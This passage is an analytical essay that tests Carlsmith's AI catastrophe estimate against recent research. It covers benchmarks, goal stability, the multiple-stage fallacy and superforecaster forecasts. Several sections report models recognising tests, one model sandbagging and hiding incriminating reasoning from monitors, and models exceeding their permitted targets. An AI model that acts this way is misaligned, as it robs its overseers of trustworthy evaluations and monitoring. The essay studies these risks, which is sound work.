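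He also noted that the AI systems of 2021 mostly lacked planning, awareness or both, and thought the most economically important systems of the future might lack them too. That evidence now points the other way, because companies sell agents that work through long tasks by themselves. The argument about specialisation still stands. So does the warning about inferring abilities from tasks, because a high score on a test of agents shows that a model can do the work but not how it does it.

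### Benchmark scores and the general factor

Researchers can check whether abilities rise together by scoring many models on many standard tests (benchmarks). They can then use factor analysis to estimate how few hidden quantities, called factors, could account for the correlations between the scores. If one factor accounts for most of the correlations, a model that does well on one test will usually do well on the others.

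Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether skill at agentic and professional work forms a separate factor. The data covered twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Four imitate paid work or multi-step tool use, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, in which a model works at a command line. The other eight cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. Only 96 entries had scores on all twelve, and some were the same model at different reasoning settings.

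In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. A standard check, which compares the factors with those that random data would produce, supported keeping only one. By that rule, the four work benchmarks do not measure a separate ability. When Zhu kept all three factors, these four did group together, but the factors were strongly correlated, at around 0.7 for two of the pairs.

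This is evidence that models good at academic tests also tend to be good agents, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest second factor. Zhu also predicted each work benchmark from the other eleven. A simple average explained 77% of the variation between models, and a version with three factors explained 81%. Using three factors also improved predictions for most of the academic benchmarks, so the improvement isn't evidence of a special agentic skill. With a different prediction method, the three-factor version did worse than the simple average.

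Two other analyses found a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its scores came from the same leaderboard operator as Zhu's, so the two results are not independent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the main component explains 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. It also reports an exception, a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge. That figure could be based on as few as five models, the minimum the analysis allowed, so it is weak evidence that the two skills are separate.

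Ryan Kearns tested the role of scale more directly in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Zhu reports that Kearns found one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation among models on another leaderboard, and that it rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

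If size were the only thing linking the tests, controlling for size should have reduced the correlation to about zero, but it fell by only a quarter. Scale probably accounts for more than that, since the number of parameters leaves out the amount of data and computation, but something else also makes these scores rise together.

### Awareness and the size of the model

Factor analyses of ordinary benchmarks leave out awareness. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it in 18 models with more than 14,000 questions covering 15 abilities, such as judging one's own confidence, keeping track of what other people believe, and recognising whether a conversation is part of a test. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and larger and more advanced models tended to do better.

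General ability did not reliably predict the awareness score, however. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B had almost identical ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, but Li and colleagues report a gap of 24.2 between them on awareness. The gap is presumably a percentage, not a number of points, because it exceeds the whole range of overall scores. Two of the 15 abilities got worse as overall awareness rose: listing the facts the model had used to solve a problem, and giving consistent answers to questions such as what its favourite ice cream flavour is.

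Neither of those abilities has much to do with strategic awareness. Recognising a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, is closer to it. This was the only ability on which the median model beat all three groups of human participants. But like the situational awareness in Hadshar's review, it need not include any knowledge of power.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues measured how evaluation awareness changes with size across 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the internal activity that test prompts and ordinary prompts produced, and found the direction in which the two differed most. They then checked how well this direction, called a probe, separated test prompts from ordinary ones in a set of 400 new prompts. The separation improved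 with size along a smooth curve, which they concluded developers could use to forecast awareness in larger models.

The earlier study excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the curve, because they might have seen the test questions in training. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, put them back and tested more sizes within each family. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect score.

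| Family and size (billions of parameters) | Probe score | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 | 0.730 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2, 2 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2, 9 | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2, 27 | 0.586 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 | 0.873 | 0.508 |
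| Llama 3.2, 3 | 0.694 | 0.515 |

In the Gemma 2 family, awareness fell on both measures as model size increased. In the Qwen family, it went up and down. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test questions and found none, which weakens the reason for leaving Qwen out.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that Qwen 2.5 does not follow the curve, and they tested different generations of Gemma and Llama. Neither included a model close in size to today's best. Together they show that some families become more aware of tests as they grow and others do not, at least up to a few tens of billions of parameters. If the link came from scale alone, it should be more regular across families.

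The evidence from the largest models comes mostly from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 described far greater situational awareness than in earlier models. By the autumn of 2026, evaluation awareness was common. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast.

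Awareness has generally increased with newer models, but the most capable models are not always the most aware. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that it voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than prior models, even though Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models were more capable. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* notes that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than Mythos did, although one set of automated tests showed the opposite. Counting these mentions is a crude measure, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of tests was "not always verbalized".

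### Whether goals become more stable

The evidence on goal stability is more evenly divided. Three groups of studies have examined it in different ways, and the results within each group are mixed.

Some tests give an agent a goal and then pressure it to abandon that goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025), all the agents drifted when the task was long and the pressure strong, though agents of different capability differed greatly in how much they drifted. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models in a simulated investment firm. The agent's instructions were to maximise profit, while messages from colleagues and news reports urged it to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, drifted, and the seven newer ones barely did.

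The apparent rise in goal stability with capability was less clear when Menon and colleagues had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Models that reason at length before they answer resisted better, though some identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it properly. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all versions of the experiment. Size does not explain the pattern, since in the main takeover test GPT-5-mini, a small model, held to its goal while Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, did not.

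These experiments measure obedience as well as goal stability. In one, the researchers changed the agent's official goal halfway through, and Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the agents no longer followed their instructions, but by the definition of goal stability used here, their goals were stable. Such agents could be harder to correct than agents whose goals do change.

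In a second group of studies, researchers ask models to choose between outcomes and check whether their choices are consistent. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested 23 models. Large models rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the rate of such contradictions fell below 1% for the largest. A single scale of values also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

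Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, put a harder question to models, using outcomes from the same list. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared each version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison only if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 were:

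| GPT-5.4 version | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Full size | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model was the most consistent in both columns. Reasoning helped all three, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. The test counts one small dip in seven steps as a failure, so it may exaggerate how incoherent the models are. Unlike the earlier test, it also checks whether a model's preferences carry over to cases it has not yet judged. A forecaster worried about an AI that pursues the same objective in new situations should probably give that more weight.

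Studies of the third kind look at how models fail. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts. One part is bias, the consistent error that a model with a wrong goal would make. The other is variation from one attempt to the next. They measured incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from this variation.

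The longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became, whether on science questions, programming tasks or questions about safety. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the data for the hardest questions were very noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models were made larger, their grasp of the goal improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

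"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is a reasonable inference from the errors it measured, but a model that guesses erratically on hard multiple-choice chemistry questions might still have steady objectives. Larger models also make fewer errors overall, so random errors may make up a growing share only because systematic errors have fallen faster.

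Taken together, these results give scale no clear effect on goal stability. Training models to reason seems to matter more, although long reasoning brings incoherent errors with it. The earlier four-property example assumed that goal stability rises from 60% to 75% if scaling goes far enough. If it stays at 60% either way, the joint probability falls from 45.4% to

0.65 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.60 = 36.3%

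and the estimate of catastrophe falls from 4.5% to 3.6%. A forecaster who includes goal stability should therefore not assume that it comes along with the other properties.

### Why released models are weak evidence of a common cause

A correlation across released models is easy to find but hard to interpret. Capability, planning and strategic awareness could rise together because developers worked on each of them, even if none improves the others and they don't all come from making models bigger. Newer cars, for example, have better brakes and better screens than older ones because manufacturers worked on both.

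Pooling older and newer AI models can produce a correlation between capability and planning even if the two are independent within each generation. Suppose that 20% of older models are highly capable and 20% plan well, while both figures are 80% for newer models. If the properties are independent within each generation, 4% of older models and 64% of newer ones have both. With equal numbers of older and newer models, 34% of all models have both, compared with the 25% (50% × 50%) expected if the properties were independent across all models.

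Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in models' scores on the general factor. Removing its effect cut the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the drop could be due to chance. In a smaller set of models with known training computation, removing the effects of both release date and computation did not produce a larger drop than removing the effect of release date alone. Scale may still matter, because later models are usually larger and the two effects are hard to separate.

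Developers often change many things in one release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes changes to the training data, to how the company grades answers during training and to its training against attacks. Astra's success rate at resisting instructions hidden in web pages and documents rose from 96.23% to 99.79% after OpenAI trained it against an automated attacker. Astra is also much better than its predecessor at hacking. The two abilities improved together, but OpenAI designed training specifically for resisting hidden instructions.

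Differences between developers also suggest that capability and planning don't always rise together. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared how agents go about their tasks and found that two Claude models and Kimi-K3 were the most "planful". GPT-5.1 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-Mini were the least, and almost every OpenAI model scored below zero. A strong model can therefore show little planning in its behaviour, although it may plan without showing it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) found that one scale of capability predicts most benchmark scores well, but an earlier analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension that its author called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Differences in what developers aim for could explain both patterns.

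Comparing different sizes of one model family is better evidence, because the developer and much of the training are the same. The comparison is still imperfect because developers now often train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this may explain why GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full model. A cleaner experiment would train models of several sizes on the same data, without training them for agentic work, and then test them all for planning and awareness.

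The link between capability and planning can hold even when its cause is uncertain. If every leading developer trains for both because customers want both, capable systems will still plan. But the cause affects what could break the link. Laws or customers could persuade developers to stop building systems that plan, but neither could easily prevent planning if it emerged in every large model without being trained for.

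### The first two premises in late 2026

Results from current agents greatly weaken Carlsmith's doubts about his first two premises. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety rules. According to OpenAI, this means that with the right tools Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with nobody guiding each step. Research ability has also grown. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller.

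According to Forkast, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could attack software supply chains in simulated environments. Astra wrote malicious code, created fake identities and slipped the code into shared repositories. This is some evidence of planning, because such an attack takes several steps in a workable order. It is also some evidence of strategic awareness, because the attacker needs a model of how access works and how others will react, including whether the fake identities will fool them.

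Demand for planning systems already exists, which gives companies an incentive to build them. OpenAI released Astra despite its hacking ability, and devoted significant computing power to monitoring every use of it that involved tools. The company then built "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

There is still some doubt about whether current systems have all three properties. An AI that can hack without guidance may not outperform the best hackers, and a company's own report of a research result is weaker evidence than a broad comparison with human scientists. An agent might also succeed by repeating familiar sequences of actions, with less planning than its results suggest, or it might know about power without using that knowledge in its plans. But the premises only need to come true by 2070, which leaves 44 years for current systems to improve.

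Values of 97% for capability, 95% for planning and 95% for strategic awareness seem reasonable on this evidence. If the three are independent, their joint probability is

0.97 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 87.5%

The joint probability of the three properties is at most 95%, the smallest of their individual probabilities, and at least 87%. The table compares the result with the earlier illustrative example, keeping the product of Carlsmith's last four premises at 0.0988.

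| Probabilities of capability, planning and awareness | Joint probability if independent | Highest joint probability | Estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65%, 80%, 80% | 41.6% | 65% | 4.1% to 6.4% |
| 97%, 95%, 95% | 87.5% | 95% | 8.6% to 9.4% |

Positive correlation can raise the new estimate by no more than 9%, compared with 56% for the earlier one. Most of the increase from 4.1% to about 9% comes from the higher probabilities, and hardly any from assumptions about how they are correlated.

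A more sceptical forecaster would get a similar answer. With planning at 90% and awareness at 85%, the joint probability is 74.2% if the properties are independent and at most 85% if they are positively correlated, so the estimate is between 7.3% and 8.4%. For anyone who accepts that such systems are close to feasible, correlation among the three properties therefore makes little difference to the estimate. The remaining question is whether the properties are correlated with the later premises.

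### Whether the link reaches the alignment premise

Strategic awareness could raise Carlsmith's 40% estimate for alignment difficulty, because an aware system may behave well only when it recognises a test. Developers would then see good results from a misaligned system and release it.

Current models show signs of the problem. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show, and it added a note after release that an absence of failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in every setting. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over the written reasoning that monitors read and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being caught. In most of these experiments, researchers told the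 model to evade its monitors, so the results show an ability rather than a tendency.

The philosopher David Wallace, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, and an anonymous reviewer suggested a link in the opposite direction. Building capable agents may require developers to understand or control the agents' goals. An agent that pursues the wrong objective on ordinary jobs is a bad product, so a company that can't steer its agents may never get them to work well enough to be dangerous. If so, the existence of capable planners would be evidence that developers had solved at least part of the alignment problem.

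Recent measurements fit this suggestion fairly well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on an earlier security incident, in which a model facing a difficult or impossible task might go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Anthropic reports that its less capable Sonnet 5 was also less aligned than its Opus and Mythos models.

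But these measurements across released models have the weakness already described. Developers trained the newer models to be both more capable and better behaved, so the improvement doesn't show that one requires the other. The tests also become less trustworthy as models get better at recognising them. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved during hacking tests. Agents that stay within their limits on ordinary jobs may still seek power in situations no developer has tested, which is the kind of failure Carlsmith's premise covers.

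The direction of the link may depend on how planning arises. If developers build planners on purpose, they have to specify what the agents should pursue and can check whether they pursue it, as the reviewers' suggestion requires. If planning is a byproduct of scale, a system may have objectives that nobody chose and that its developers don't know to look for. Evidence that planning comes with scale would then raise the probability of the alignment premise as well as the first two premises.

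The effect on the total is larger than anything that correlation among the three properties can now do. Take 90% for the joint probability of the first two premises, and leave damage, disempowerment and catastrophe at Carlsmith's values, which multiply to 0.247:

| Probability of alignment difficulty | Estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 25% (capable agents require control of their goals) | 5.6% |
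| 40% (Carlsmith's figure) | 8.9% |
| 55% (awareness hides misalignment) | 12.2% |

The 25% and 55% are illustrative. A forecaster who finds both arguments equally persuasive could average them, get 40% again and leave the estimate at 8.9%. But strategic awareness that hides misalignment would also make the damage premise more probable, since people would deploy more systems that later misbehave. The average estimate across the two cases would then be above 8.9%, even if alignment difficulty still averaged 40%.

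## Conditioning each premise on the ones before it

The calculations so far take the conditional probabilities as given. Forecasters usually estimate them by imagining that the earlier premises have come true and judging how likely the next one then looks. Critics of multiplied estimates argue that people do this badly, in ways that tend to make the product too low.

### Nate Silver's six stages

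The standard example comes from Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. His article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", listed six stages Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. Silver put the chance of passing each one at 50% at best, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

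By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Yudkowsky used this gap to illustrate the multiple-stage fallacy in a Facebook post that year. Silver later wrote that his site had "basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported.

A 2% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, since about one in fifty such events should. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later account on an explanatory website, accepts that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. It criticizes the 50% he gave each late stage, because if Trump had already passed four stages, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought.

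Suppose there is a 10% chance that Trump's support is lasting, in which case he has a 90% chance of passing each stage. Otherwise his support is shallow and he has a 45% chance of passing each stage. His chance of passing the first stage is then about 50%, as Silver said, but his chance of passing the next one rises with every stage he passes.

| Stage | Chance of passing, given the earlier stages | Chance that support is lasting, once he has passed |
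|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 18% |
| 2 | 53% | 31% |
| 3 | 59% | 47% |
| 4 | 66% | 64% |
| 5 | 74% | 78% |
| 6 | 80% | 88% |

These conditional probabilities multiply to 6.1%, about four times Silver's figure. In the model, Trump has a 59% chance of passing the last two stages once he has passed the first four. Lasting support is a common cause of success at every stage, just as tainted food was the common cause of the two actors' illness.

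The comparison between 25% and 74% exaggerates Silver's mistake a little. His 50% had to cover every way Trump could reach the fifth stage, including narrowly. Traders in the markets knew how he had reached it and how many delegates he had.

### The three faults

One of the three problems Yudkowsky lists with this kind of forecast is the failure to update, which Silver's example shows. Yudkowsky doubts that knowing the rule is enough to avoid this failure, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. Even a real surprise may not be enough. In *Did data journalism lose*, a writer for the Princeton Election Consortium complained that FiveThirtyEight had committed itself to the six stages and stuck to the theory as evidence against it came in.

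Another problem is that an event may not need all the stages on the list. Arbital notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention, so the sixth stage was hardly an obstacle. Whether an AI catastrophe could happen without one of Carlsmith's premises being true is a separate question from whether he conditioned them properly.

The last problem is that people avoid very high probabilities. To reach the markets' 74%, a forecaster had to give Trump something like 90% for one of the remaining stages and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky thinks these numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to point to, especially to readers who know how often people are wrong when they say they are 90% sure.

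The effect grows with the number of stages. If an event with a true probability of 90% is split into ten stages, each equally probable given the ones before, every stage needs a probability of about 99%. A forecaster who never goes above 95% for a stage will get at most 60% overall, and one who never goes above 90% will get at most 35%. Yudkowsky points out that a sceptic who wants a low answer therefore has a motive to list more stages.

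A long list of premises doesn't always produce a low estimate, though. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, an estimate from the summer of 2026, considers eleven possible reasons not to expect an AI catastrophe. Multiplying the probabilities that each one fails gives 42.22%. The result is this high because the author dismissed several of the reasons as never having been plausible. The eleven probabilities average about 92%, higher than many cautious forecasters would accept.

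### Granting capability without rethinking planning

The first fault Yudkowsky describes applies to the properties of an APS system. Suppose a forecaster gives planning an 80% chance overall, and still gives it 80% after assuming that AI systems can outperform the best human scientists. That is correct only if the arrival of such systems would be no evidence about planning.

Advanced capability would usually be evidence about planning, because capability is more likely to arrive by some routes than by others. For example, developers might rely mainly on general-purpose models trained at large scale (60%) or on specialised tools (40%). If advanced capability has a probability of 85% on the first route and 35% on the second, its overall probability is 65%. If planning has a probability of 95% on the first route and 57.5% on the second, its overall probability is 80%.

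Once the forecaster assumes that advanced capability has arrived, the general-purpose route becomes more probable:

0.60 × 0.85 ÷ 0.65 = 78%

Planning then has a probability of

0.78 × 0.95 + 0.22 × 0.575 = 87%

The forecaster who stays at 80% has assumed capability but left the two routes at 60% and 40%. This gives a joint probability of 52% for capability and planning, when it should be about 56%.

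Assuming one premise could also lower the probability of the next. If specialised tools were the more likely way to beat human experts, assuming capability would make planning less probable. Conditioning therefore means working out how the earlier premises affect each later one, and it is a mistake to add a few percentage points to every premise as a precaution.

The more surprising a premise is, the more a forecaster learns by assuming it is true. At the 97% suggested earlier for capability, assuming that it will arrive hardly changes the later estimates. Most of the room for error is now in Carlsmith's later premises, because a forecaster who thinks a trillion-dollar AI disaster is unlikely has to imagine a world quite different from the one they expect before judging what would follow.

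### Carlsmith's own checks

Carlsmith knew about these problems and cited Yudkowsky on them. He warned about underrating correlation, and he also thought that reluctance to give any premise a very high probability could make the answer depend on the number of premises.

He also warned that the opposite approach, using very few premises or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. He added that a bias in one method does not show that another method is better, and that some events require many conditions. He suggested that expanding his argument into more premises might be valuable, to reveal any conditions hidden inside the six.

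As a check, he wrote the three-premise version described earlier, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If his reluctance to use high numbers had been lowering the total, the shorter list should have given a higher answer than the 5.1% from six premises. For example, if he had set every premise at nine-tenths of the right value, six premises would give 53% of the true total and three would give 73%, so the shorter list should have given about 7%.

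The check is weaker than it looks because Carlsmith produced both sets of numbers. He says he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions, so part of the agreement was deliberate. He had also grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises and did not expect the reformulations to remove much bias, although he found cross-checking somewhat helpful. His positively worded version gave the same result.

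None of this tests whether he updated enough. Someone who underestimates how dangerous the world would be after a trillion-dollar disaster can make the same mistake with a list of three premises. A better test would give the long list to one randomly chosen group of forecasters and the short list to another, and ask a third group for a direct estimate.

### Is it enough to say "I conditioned"?

Defenders of multiplied estimates can reply to Yudkowsky that the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is an identity, so splitting an event into stages cannot by itself change its probability. A low answer can be wrong only if one of the conditional probabilities is wrong or the event doesn't need every stage.

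This is correct, so nobody can refute an estimate by counting its stages. But to estimate the sixth premise of an argument, a forecaster has to imagine the first five coming true, and in practice people may consistently get that wrong. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying conditional probabilities systematically gives answers that are too low, though its author was only about 75% confident in the post's claims.

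The argument goes back to a post by Yudkowsky that criticized an estimate of whether cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Jeff Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going right, and had explained this in a footnote. For example, he gave a low probability to simulating his brain being too expensive, because he thought computers would probably be very cheap if the technology had got that far.

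Kaufman admitted that it is hard to fully absorb an imagined surprise, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A comment accompanying the EA Forum's copy of Yudkowsky's text describes what he may have missed. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, there would have to be some explanation, such as cryonics becoming a large and successful industry. In that world most of the later obstacles would also be less likely, including the failure to develop revival technology. Adjusting around 30 probabilities for every such explanation would be daunting.

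A similar dispute followed the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated the risk of extinction or loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6%. The estimate multiplies the chances that five things which could prevent disaster all fail:

| What could prevent disaster | Probability that it does | Probability that it fails |
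|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 30% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, saying that each probability assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied that a forecaster can say this and still commit the fallacy. He objected in particular to the blogger's use of an "outside view", a general sense that such things are uncertain, at every step. Harms argued that a forecaster who has already made many specific assumptions has to think about the specific world they describe.

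His own example makes AI look more dangerous. To survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity must survive it in each year. A forecaster who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might give that year a modest 99%. Doing the same for all hundred years gives

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

for the chance that AI kills everyone. Caution about high probabilities pulls down the probability of whichever outcome needs all the stages, which in this case is survival.

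Harms is right that calling the probabilities conditional does little to show that they are correct, but he still has to show which of the blogger's numbers is wrong. The most likely error is the 70% chance that better alignment methods work, the same chance the blogger gives ordinary training. If ordinary training has already failed on systems that could overpower humanity, alignment is probably harder than the blogger expects. Lowering the 70% to 50%, and the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 40%, raises the estimate from 2.6% to 6.5%.

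The shutdown figure should arguably be left alone or even raised, because systems that are hard to align might cause more alarming accidents early on, giving people more warning. People who condition carefully can still disagree about what to infer from a failure, and the word "fallacy" doesn't help resolve that disagreement.

Critics also sometimes attack a premise the forecaster didn't write. One critic on LessWrong described Carlsmith's 80% as the chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, which would be absurdly low. The 80% is the chance that there will be strong incentives to build systems with all three properties, once they are feasible. Another approach might be more competitive by then, so a figure below 100% is defensible even though companies now spend heavily on agents.

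### What psychologists have found

Psychological research gives some support to both sides. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the conjunction fallacy by describing a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

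People also overestimate the probability that a long series of likely events will all happen. In a 1973 study, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between betting on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red and betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet has only a 48% chance of winning. The high probability of each draw seems to have made the whole sequence feel likely.

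A detailed story about AI takeover has the same structure as the bet on seven draws, and people who judge it directly may overestimate its probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps would correct this error. However, Arbital warns that readers who have heard of the conjunction fallacy may be too easily persuaded that an outcome is unlikely by anyone who lists enough stages.

Splitting an event into parts also changes how probable people think it is. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Listing the causes reminds people of some they had overlooked, or people give each one some probability simply because it is on the list.

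Carlsmith's six premises also give six ways for the catastrophe not to happen, and assigning each way a little probability can lower the multiplied estimate by making safety look more likely. Kaufman found an error of this kind in his first cryonics estimate, which had so many "other" categories that the probability of failing for other reasons had reached 75%. He corrected it in a later version, but says that Yudkowsky still regarded the model as an "unpacking" trick.

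Splitting a catastrophe into separate routes tends to push the estimate up instead. The EA Forum writer TFD calls this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 3% probability, the total is 30%, but a forecaster who rates each at 6% gets 60%. TFD notes that people seldom add up the probabilities explicitly and are more likely to call the case for something "disjunctive", which leaves the overestimate implicit.

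Laboratory studies cannot show which error is larger in forecasts about AI, because they use questions with known or checkable answers. Kaufman's evidence for splitting comes from business, where companies often estimate how many visitors will become customers by estimating each step. He reports that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But companies can measure each step using data on past customers, and no such data exist for AI takeovers. The laboratory studies suggest that direct and staged estimates go wrong for different reasons, so it is useful to make both.

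### The superforecasters' review

The best test of Carlsmith's argument by outside forecasters ran from 2022 to 2023. The forecasting company Good Judgment recruited "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to read his report and assign their own probabilities to its premises. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker, started the project. After the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith at the time, took over and recommended a $231,000 contract.

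The forecasters first worked alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could question each other and revise their answers. A final round followed in May 2023. The group's figures are the medians of everyone's last forecasts.

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Superforecasters' running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 80.0% |
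| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 72.0% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 41.8% |
| Damage | 65% | 25% | 10.4% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 1% | |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. For the last three, theirs multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Most of that difference comes from the disempowerment premise. The superforecasters thought misaligned AI had only a 5% chance of going on to disempower practically everyone, even after it had caused a trillion dollars of damage.

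One forecaster also gave two sets of answers, one for each of two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them in the public spreadsheet.

The survey described the multiple-stage fallacy, in which forecasters might fail to condition on the earlier premises or might avoid suitably extreme probabilities. It then asked forecasters whether the product of their answers differed significantly from their direct estimate of the probability that all six premises would be true, and if so in which direction. The product of the group's medians is 0.2%, and the stated overall probability is five times higher, as critics of staged estimates would predict. Alternative routes to disaster can't explain the gap, because the overall question also covered only worlds in which all six premises hold.

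Yet the gap does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because medians need not multiply. Imagine three forecasters who judge only the last two premises:

| Forecaster | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 5.0% |
| C | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
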